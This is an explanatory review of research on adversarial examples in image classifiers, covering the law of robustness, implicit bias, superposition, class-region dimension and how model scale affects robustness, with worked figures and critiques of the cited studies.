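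CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A network with 10 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.9. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values, so nd is about 1.9 × 10¹¹, and a network with 25 million parameters would need a constant of at least 88.

These calculations set the omitted constants to 1, but the constants in the proof make the bound much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with a bound that is divided by 2⁹, or 512. Even if every other factor were 1, the lower bound of 88 for ImageNet would shrink to 0.17. That is uninformative, because any function that gives +1 and −1 at two points less than 2 apart already has a Lipschitz constant above 1. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the required size grows, but not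 for calculating how many parameters a particular network needs.

The number of pixel values also overstates how many ways photographs vary. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for a smaller "effective dimension", and have proved this for some curved surfaces within the space of inputs. The choice of dimension greatly changes the network size the law predicts.

| Dataset | Training images | Dimension | Parameters needed for L ≈ 1 |
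|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 (all values) | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 150,528 (all values) | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 40 | 5.1 × 10⁷ |
| ImageNet, full collection | 14 million | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |

The last row corresponds to Bubeck and Sellke's estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They noted that robustly trained ImageNet networks had only 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time, and raised the possibility that robust models didn't exist yet simply because networks were too small. They also cite a published estimate of 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. If 40 were the right dimension to use, those networks would already have been large enough, and size would not explain why they weren't robust. But the scale of the data matters too, because a sphere of radius 0.1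 behaves in the theorem as if it had 100 times its actual dimension, which would turn 40 into 4,000.

As a rough check, Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on adversarially trained MNIST networks. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". The predicted range is wide enough to fit many outcomes, and the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images, whereas the theorem concerns ℓ2 distances and the fit to training data.

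### Necessary but not sufficient

Bubeck and Sellke's proof that the law is nearly tight uses a large, smooth network that fits its training data but can't classify new points. They build a function with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a smooth bump on each training example. The bump has the height of the example's label and falls to zero within a distance of 1. For random points on a sphere, the bumps don't interfere with one another, so the function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But a new random point is about 1.41 from every training point, so the function is zero there.

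A network that is too small must be steep somewhere, but the law doesn't determine where. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so most ordinary images could lie in flat regions.

The law therefore gives a reason to expect that small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly, but not that large networks will, unless the training method favors smooth solutions.

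### Training that misses the robust network

Many different weight settings usually fit the same training data, and gradient methods tend to reach some of these settings over others. Researchers call this implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) identifies a setting in which this bias favours non-robust networks.

They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. Earlier work had shown that if such a network keeps training after it classifies every example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions approach those that make the sum of squared weights as small as possible while keeping every training output at least 1 in the correct direction. Strictly, the proportions approach those of a stationary point of this minimization problem.

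Small weights favour units that serve many examples at once, so they don't necessarily make a network smooth. Comparing two networks shows this effect. Both correctly classify 1,000 exactly perpendicular examples in 3,072 dimensions, each labelled +1 or −1.

| Network | Perturbation needed to change an answer | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit for each example | At least 13.9 | About 2,000 |
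| One direction shared by all examples | 1.75 | About 2.3 |

The first network is the robust one that Vardi and colleagues construct. Each of its units responds to one example and stays at zero for the rest, so an attacker gains nothing by targeting the others. The second network computes a linear score with the weights Σ y_i x_i / d, where y_i is the label of example x_i. It outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every example and needs only two ReLUs. But the slope is √(1,000/3,072), or 0.57, so the boundary is only 1/0.57 = 1.75 away from inputs of length 55.

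Gradient training may not converge to exactly this linear network, but Vardi and colleagues proved that every network it can converge to in their setting is vulnerable to perturbations of a similar size. If there are m training examples and neither class is rare, a perturbation of length about √(d/m) along Σ y_i x_i, with opposite signs for the two classes, changes the predicted class of every training example. This length decreases with more examples, making the network easier to attack, and doesn't depend on the network's width.

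The perturbation is universal, and it depends only on the training data, so it also transfers between all such networks trained on the same examples. The labels in the theorem can be random, so none of this requires features that predict the labels of new inputs. But if the data are random, a network trained on a separate set of examples would have an unrelated weak direction. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, so structure common to both halves must have contributed.

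The theorem allows at most about d/3 examples even if they are exactly perpendicular, and far fewer if they overlap. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many images as input dimensions, and its images are strongly correlated. Vardi and colleagues relaxed the condition to cover only the examples whose outputs are exactly at the minimum of 1. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation changed nearly all the labels in datasets with many more than d examples, and its size stayed the same when they changed the network's width.

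*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the analysis to clustered inputs. The same bias that helps a ReLU network classify new inputs correctly can leave it vulnerable to small perturbations. Min and Vidal replied in 2024 that the outcome depends on the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input. When they replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, gradient training produced a robust network on this kind of data. The bias therefore depends on the combination of data, network design and training method, and a proof about one combination may not apply to another. None of these results applies to adversarial training, which minimises a different loss.

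### Width, depth and initialisation

Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether size helps, partly because they study different networks. Bubeck and Sellke consider the best possible network of a given size, which more parameters can only improve. Vardi and colleagues study the network that ordinary training finds, and in their setting extra width doesn't help.

In 2022 Zhu and colleagues studied the average effect of perturbations instead of the worst case. Extra width reduced robustness when a network had few parameters relative to its data, but increased it when there were many. Extra depth helped under one common initialisation (the rule that sets the scale of the random starting weights) and hurt under two others. In the same year, Hassani and Javanmard analysed adversarial training in a simple model that trains only the last layer on top of fixed random features, and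 showed that adding parameters can increase its error under attack.

The law of robustness suggests that a deeper network may be smoother than a shallower one with the same number of parameters, but Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth gives this advantage. For a network with D layers, their bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), which falls as D grows. This form of the bound allows layers to magnify their inputs enormously. If the product of the layers' magnification factors stays moderate, as many training methods try to ensure, depth almost disappears from the bound.

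### A claim about language models

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, first released in February 2026) claims more directly that capacity brings robustness. It studies in-context learning, in which a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In its theory, each task is to predict a number y from inputs x, where y = x·β plus noise, and the model has to infer β from N examples.

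The adversary doesn't alter an image or a sentence slightly. It shifts the distribution from which the tasks' β values come, by a distance of at most ρ. For a model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of a prompt, the error is at most

ordinary error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

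Here d is the number of entries in β, m is the size of each attention head (a component of the layer), and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this bound that the shift a model can tolerate grows with √m, so a model with heads four times as large should tolerate twice the shift.

The role of m is the weakest part of the argument. The paper shows that the best model of this kind makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Neither the formula for those predictions nor the bound on their sensitivity to β contains m. The factor √(d/m) enters only through another constant in the proof.

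In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They found that a model must be able to learn in context before it can do so robustly, but they describe the results from these models only as "qualitative evidence". In such a comparison, a larger model may do better under a shift simply because it is better at the task. The tests also don't cover models above 7 billion parameters or an attacker who searches for the most damaging prompt.

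## From 2021: how networks represent features and classes

The law of robustness doesn't explain why a network's output changes so sharply close to ordinary photographs. From 2021, several groups looked for an explanation in how trained networks place the boundaries between classes and store what they have learned.

### Dimples in the decision boundary

Tanay and Griffin pictured natural images as a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, with a tilted class boundary cutting through it. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that in deep networks the boundary lies almost flat against the sheet. In their account, the boundary first moves quickly towards the sheet during training until the two nearly coincide. Then it slowly bends into shallow dimples, so that it passes just below images of cats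 and just above images of guacamole. They observed both phases in small networks trained on points from a line or a plane.

The dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. This makes training easier, but it also means an attacker only has to move a cat picture a short distance straight down. Real pictures of guacamole lie in a different direction, along the sheet, so the perturbation looks like noise, not guacamole.

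Shamir and colleagues also interpret the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues geometrically. The attack pushes cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it, and each image is relabelled as the class it was pushed into. A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. This is roughly where the first network's boundary was, so unaltered cats are on the cat side. For this to work on new photographs, the dimples must also extend to cats that were not in the training set. Shamir and colleagues only suggest that broad, gentle dimples might do so.

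Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had already measured whether adversarial examples leave the sheet. They generated images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew which images belonged to the sheet. For nearly every adversarial example, the closest point on the sheet was the original image, so the attack had left the sheet almost at right angles.

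That agrees with the dimpled model, but nearly any small change would do the same. The images had 784 pixels, so if the sheet has ten dimensions, a random perturbation has on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of its squared length along the sheet.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the sheet. They trained generators that turn a short list of numbers into an image of one class, and attacked the numbers instead of the pixels. A network then misclassified an 8 that had lost its tail and a pullover that had lost its collar. Such examples were much harder to find than those made by attacking pixels, and usually changed the image more. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary errors on new images, and training on them improved accuracy on unmodified images. The datasets were small and simple, and on most of them the generators only approximated the sheet. Still, the results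 suggest that not every adversarial example lies off the sheet, so an account that assumes this can't be complete. The dimpled model is more plausible as a description of the smallest perturbations.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation concerns how networks represent features. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, and many researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied how a network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active in any one image, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

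If feature i has direction v_i and strength a_i, the activations are h = Σ a_i v_i. When all directions have length 1, the network reads feature j as

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j·v_i)

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It would be zero if all directions were at right angles.

Suppose a layer with two numbers stores three features, and the network answers with the class whose feature has the highest reading.

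| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| True strength before the attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reading before the attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| True strength after the attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reading after the attack | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The attacker changes only feature 3, but the network's answer changes from 1 to 2. Feature 1 is still the strongest, so the new answer is wrong. With a third dimension, the readings would equal the true strengths, and the same change would not affect the readings for features 1 and 2.

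The arrangement of features matters as well as their number. If feature 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71), strengthening it would raise the readings of features 1 and 2 equally, so the gap between them would not change. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use a pair of arrangements like this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to argue that two networks with the same number of dimensions can be vulnerable to quite different attacks.

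### Changing the amount of superposition

Stevinson and colleagues built a larger version of this task. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network must compress the input into a layer of m numbers before it answers. Because the correct answer can be recalculated after any change, the researchers could use the error-region definition and count an attack only if it made the network wrong about the altered input.

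When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks worked. The overlaps between directions predict that the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k changes each input value in proportion to the overlap between that value's direction and v_k − v_j. PGD found nearly this perturbation, with a cosine similarity to the prediction of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction and random directions average 0.

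They then varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The rising number of classes along each row can't explain most of the drop, though it might make the task harder. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%.

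The same task offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Rotating all of a network's stored directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so it doesn't change the best attack. Two networks should therefore share adversarial examples if they arrange their features in the same way. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they don't interfere with each other, so Stevinson and colleagues used the training data to control the arrangement. They trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions, starting from different random weights.

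- When the features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the features occurred in pairs, 33% transferred.
- When the data linked all the features in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred.

Random networks have adversarial examples but give no reason for them to transfer. Here the structure of the data supplies one.

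In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them, and measured an attack's success by how much it increased the reconstruction error. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which again shows that the arrangement of features matters.

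Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training affects superposition. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. So in these small models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

### Evidence from image networks

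In real image networks, nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers can't measure superposition directly. Stevinson and colleagues therefore studied only the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer of m numbers before the class scores.

For each successful attack, they used the class directions to predict how the other classes' scores should change, then compared the predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend. Networks without a narrow layer also showed it when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, concentrated their activations in a few directions.

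Part of this result follows from the design. With m = 2, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack that changes two of the scores almost inevitably changes the rest in a fixed pattern.

They also found that as m rose from 2 to 10, interference in the last layer fell sharply, but accuracy under PGD at 2/255 barely changed. The result limits how much this kind of superposition can explain.

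| Numbers in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability doesn't simply come from reduced capacity. Giving every class its own dimension did not protect the network. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible, but their main experiments don't test that.

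Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. They expected more superposition to make the activations harder to rebuild. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately when the network had been trained against larger attacks. PGD also increased the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

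Both results have other possible explanations. An adversarially trained network may keep less detail about each image, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. The autoencoders may work badly on attacked images because those images produce unusual activations. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network, so they can't tell how much it contributes.

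Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed how a network represents its inputs by training it one layer at a time and controlling the ratio of the distances between classes to the distances within them. Its accuracy fell more slowly under attack than an ordinary network's. But the main tests used small networks, one-step attacks and random noise. Mądry and colleagues' networks trained on one-step attacks had also looked robust until they were tested with PGD.

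### Does superposition replace the feature account?

Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples, and list the relabelling experiment among the results it could explain. In their reading, the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with the target class. This explains the experiment only if some of those features also occur in real images of the target class. Otherwise, a new network that learns from cats perturbed into "deer" would not recognise real deer. The network in Ilyas and colleagues' fixed-target version did recognise many real photographs, so at least some of what the attack added must predict the class in ordinary photographs, as the feature account says.

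Superposition explains other cases better. In the three-feature example, the network treats feature 3 as evidence for class 2, although it isn't. An attack that uses feature 3 exploits this error rather than a real pattern that people ignore. Much like the "bugs" that Nakkiran constructed, the attack probably won't transfer to a network whose features are arranged differently.

The two accounts can also apply to the same pattern. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature can be robust or fragile depending on how much its direction overlaps with those of other features. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to explanations based on the data, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

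### All the images that a network calls a cat

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

Here D is the number of values in the image, p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c, and p₀ is a threshold, usually 0.9. They sampled this set as follows.

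1. Start with random noise, drawing every value evenly from between 0 and 1.
2. Move the image in the direction that most increases the log of p(c | x).
3. Reset any value that has gone below 0 or above 1 to the limit.
4. Repeat until the confidence exceeds p₀.

They estimated the dimension of the resulting images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ_j of the samples along their principal directions:

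d_PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 10. With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension d grows. Their median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2 and 1.035 for d = 20. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, so this method gives only lower bounds for the networks.

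| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Same class, ordinary network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene, such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Same scene, CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used its similarity score between a picture and a text, and required a score of at least 0.6. They got about the same dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters, and the samples for both looked like noise. No photographs show what the random letters describe, so the matches for them can't come from a predictive pattern for that "class". However, real photographs score far below the threshold. For a short, vague description, a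 matching photograph scores about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25, so the set they sampled for such a description excludes typical photographs of the thing described.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network confidently assigns exponentially more images to a class than people would, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They call this exponential misalignment and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples, because the network's "cat" region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it.

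They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, but even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. None of the samples was recognisable in a network with 43% robust accuracy, but samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable in one with 71%. Those three classes had participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80 in that network. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend. But even in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the directions in which the samples varied most matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

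### Dimension and distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the class region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is simple to derive. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid extends in d directions, so nothing can reduce the difference in the other D − d. For D = 3,072, this term is 510 when d = 10, 470 when d = 250 and only 2 when d = 3,060. A squared distance of 2 is a length of 1.4, which is less than the 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

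This agreement fails once the second term is included. In the simulation by Salvatore and colleagues, the radii ranged evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. At d = 3,072, √(d/6) is 22.6, so the second term is about 11. The paper reports a squared distance of about 50. The formula's result differs from this because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. For an ellipsoid with these radii, the squared distance is about 52, so the distance is about 7.2. This is small compared with 22.6, the typical distance between two random images, but four times what the usual budget allows.

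High dimension alone doesn't put the region near most images either, because the region must also be large. For example, a ball with a radius of 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, so the first term is zero, but the second is 468.

### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

Strictly speaking, each of these class regions has the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it stays above 0.9 for all images close enough to it, in every direction. The same holds for people, who still see a cat in a photograph after someone adds faint noise to it. The figures 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how the samples are spread, and the 10 to 20 dimensions of natural images describe a collection of photographs, not everything that people would call a cat.

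The spread of the samples depends on where the search begins. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, and a million samples would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's 3,060 is almost the same, because the search reaches high confidence after moving the noise only a short way. With a robust network, the search has to move the noise further, which adds structure that the samples share. A few strong shared directions can greatly reduce the ratio. If the noise stays intact and ten directions each gain a variance of 10, the ratio falls to about 120, although the samples still vary in all 3,072 directions.

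A low participation ratio may thus be a result of robustness instead of its cause. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from the starting noise to the region was largest for the networks with the lowest dimension, and that the distance from real photographs followed it closely. They present this as a confirmed prediction, but both quantities come from the same searches, and a network that resists small changes to an image would probably also resist small changes to noise. The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 may add to the effect. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60–70% on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the threshold selects unusually extreme images only for robust networks.

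The 18 networks also differ in design, training data and training method, any of which could affect both dimension and robustness. None of them had been trained to have a lower dimension. Testing Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires a lower dimension would require an experiment that reduces the dimension by a method other than adversarial training, then attacks the resulting network.

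## Larger image models under ordinary training

Bubeck and Sellke's law allows a large network to fit its data smoothly, but Vardi and colleagues proved that, in their setting, ordinary training produces a vulnerable network at any width. Theory therefore doesn't settle how enlarging a real image model affects its robustness when it is trained without adversarial examples. Measurements also seem to conflict, mostly because some researchers test models on corrupted images and others attack them using gradients.

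### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven design families, with 0.5 million to 144 million parameters. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change an image's label to a randomly chosen wrong class. Their best attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so the size of the perturbation was more informative than the success rate.

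More accurate networks generally needed smaller perturbations. Su and colleagues fitted a line to six networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. If a network misclassifies a share e of unaltered images, the line puts its typical ℓ∞ perturbation at

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(e)

with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The following table applies the formula to four of the six.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Perturbation on the fitted line |
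|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | 56.9% | 9.6 steps out of 255 |
| VGG 16 (2014) | 138 million | 71.5% | 6.5 steps |
| ResNet-152 (2016) | 61 million | 77.8% | 4.7 steps |
| NASNet (2017) | 89 million | 82.7% | 2.8 steps |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 are almost the same size, but fooling ResNet-152 takes only about half as much perturbation. Su and colleagues concluded that design matters more than size for robustness. Low accuracy didn't guarantee robustness either. One MobileNet, a small design for phones, was about as accurate as AlexNet but among the most vulnerable of the 18 models.

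Within three of the families, it took slightly larger ℓ∞ perturbations to fool deeper networks. But depth gave little protection against transfer. When Su and colleagues allowed large, visible changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, nearly all adversarial examples transferred between shallow and deep versions of the same design, so an attacker could have used the small version to attack the large one.

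The link between accuracy and vulnerability also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so it doesn't come from testing the better networks on harder pictures. Differences in the networks' input resolution may have contributed, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later found that higher resolution reduces the change per pixel value needed to fool a network.

### More parameters and more training images

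*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti et al., 2021) tested vision transformers (ViTs) with 86 to 632 million parameters and ResNets with 23 to 965 million. The models had been pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then trained further on ImageNet.

On 1,000 images, larger models and models with more pre-training data tended to resist PGD better. For the models pre-trained on 300 million images, the benefit of size levelled off above about 300 million parameters. However, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full range, a quarter of what is usual for ImageNet. It also took only eight steps, each one-eighth of its limit, so it could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction every time. A longer search might have found more errors.

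By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that pre-training on clean images doesn't improve robustness.

 

At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps, every model without adversarial training had close to zero robust accuracy. The larger budget explains the low scores, but not why the two studies disagree about pre-training.

The evidence on corrupted images is clearer. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) includes ViTs and ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design, in three sizes each. Some models trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, while others trained first on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images. The scores below are for ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. Each score is 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better.

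| Model and training data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, usual ImageNet only | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| ViT, pre-trained on the full collection | 47.1 | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| ConvNeXt, usual ImageNet only | 50.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained on the full collection | 56.3 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

The large ViT has about 14 times as many parameters as the small one. It scored 3.4 points better with the smaller training set and 18.2 points better with the larger one, so the benefit of size depends on the training data, at least for corruptions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that enlarging a ViT didn't help on corrupted images when it had trained only on their smallest dataset.

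### Near zero at every size

A stronger attack can make these differences disappear. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2026) tested three sizes of DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use for many tasks. Here the task was to rank a collection of photographs by embedding similarity and so find those of the same landmark.

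The score was mean average precision (mAP). For each matching photograph in a query's ranking, one calculates the share of matches among the photographs up to and including that position. The average of these shares is the query's average precision. If the two matches for a query are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all queries.

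The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3 steps out of 255 and moved an image's embedding away from its original position. MI-FGSM and SIA in the table are gradient attacks related to PGD.

| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Clean mAP | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 84.46% | 0.46% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 88.17% | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.87% |
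| ViT-L | 300 million | 88.91% | 0.46% | 0.65% | 1.56% |

Belousov and colleagues conclude that larger capacity alone offers no protection. The table supports their conclusion at this budget, but the models could still differ at smaller ones. Suppose three models typically fail after changes of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 steps. All three would score close to zero at 3 steps, although the last tolerates four times the perturbation of the first. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost nearly all its robust accuracy as the budget rose from 1 to 5 steps.

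Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each image avoids this problem. The 2023 comparison of 55 models finds it by binary search, then plots accuracy against the maximum allowed perturbation. The same plot for the three DINOv2 models would show whether it takes a larger perturbation to fool a larger model.

Size differences reappeared when Belousov and colleagues processed the pictures before encoding them. Their defence reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With three levels, mAP under SIA was 72.0% for the small model, 82.8% for the medium one and 88.9% for the large one. But the attacks in this comparison were not designed to account for the processing. The large model scored slightly higher under attack than on clean pictures processed in the same way, which suggests that the processing had removed nearly all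 of the perturbation. The result shows that larger encoders cope better with coarse colours, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who plans for the defence.

The smallest encoder did best in another defended system. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used the same three DINOv2 designs to spot defects in pictures of manufactured objects, under PGD at 8/255. The smallest model was also best at this task without an attack, but its lead was larger under attack.

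### Thirty-six pretrained models

The most optimistic figure for size comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 pretrained models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and calculated an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration. Their fitted line is

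success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

so each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the rate by about 13 points. The line gives 42% for a model the size of ResNet-50 and 20% for one the size of the largest DINOv2, whose measured rate was 10.3%.

The rate is an average over six groups of alterations: random changes in colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask, objects moved onto artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery. Many of the alterations are plainly visible, and none uses the tested model's gradients to find the most harmful change. The average therefore measures how well a model performs on a fixed set of difficult pictures, not its worst-case robustness, although Zimmerli and colleagues call the alterations black-box attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to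 future work.

This explains how DINOv2's results can differ so much between the two studies. Its larger versions had some of the lowest success rates among the 36 models, while PGD reduced all three versions that Belousov and colleagues attacked to the same 0.46% mAP. A model can become much better at recognising masked or blurred objects and still fail when a small, harmful change is made to any picture.

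### Separating size from data

The larger models among the 36 had usually been trained on more images too (the correlation between parameters and images was 0.59). On its own, a tenfold increase in data lowered the success rate by 3.2 points. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted parameters and data together, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data by only 0.5.

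The joint fit assumes that extra parameters help equally at every amount of data, which wasn't true of the ViTs on ImageNet-C. It also can't remove the effects of design, training method and data quality, all of which varied across the 36 models.

Comparisons between similar models suggest that 0.5 points is too low an estimate for the effect of data. Two versions of CLIP, the encoder that Salvatore and colleagues used to match pictures with random letters, had the same number of parameters but had learned from 400 million and 2.5 billion images, selected by related methods. The attack success rates were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. In another encoder, BEiTv2, additional fine-tuning on the larger ImageNet collection lowered the rate from 25.4% to 20.1%.

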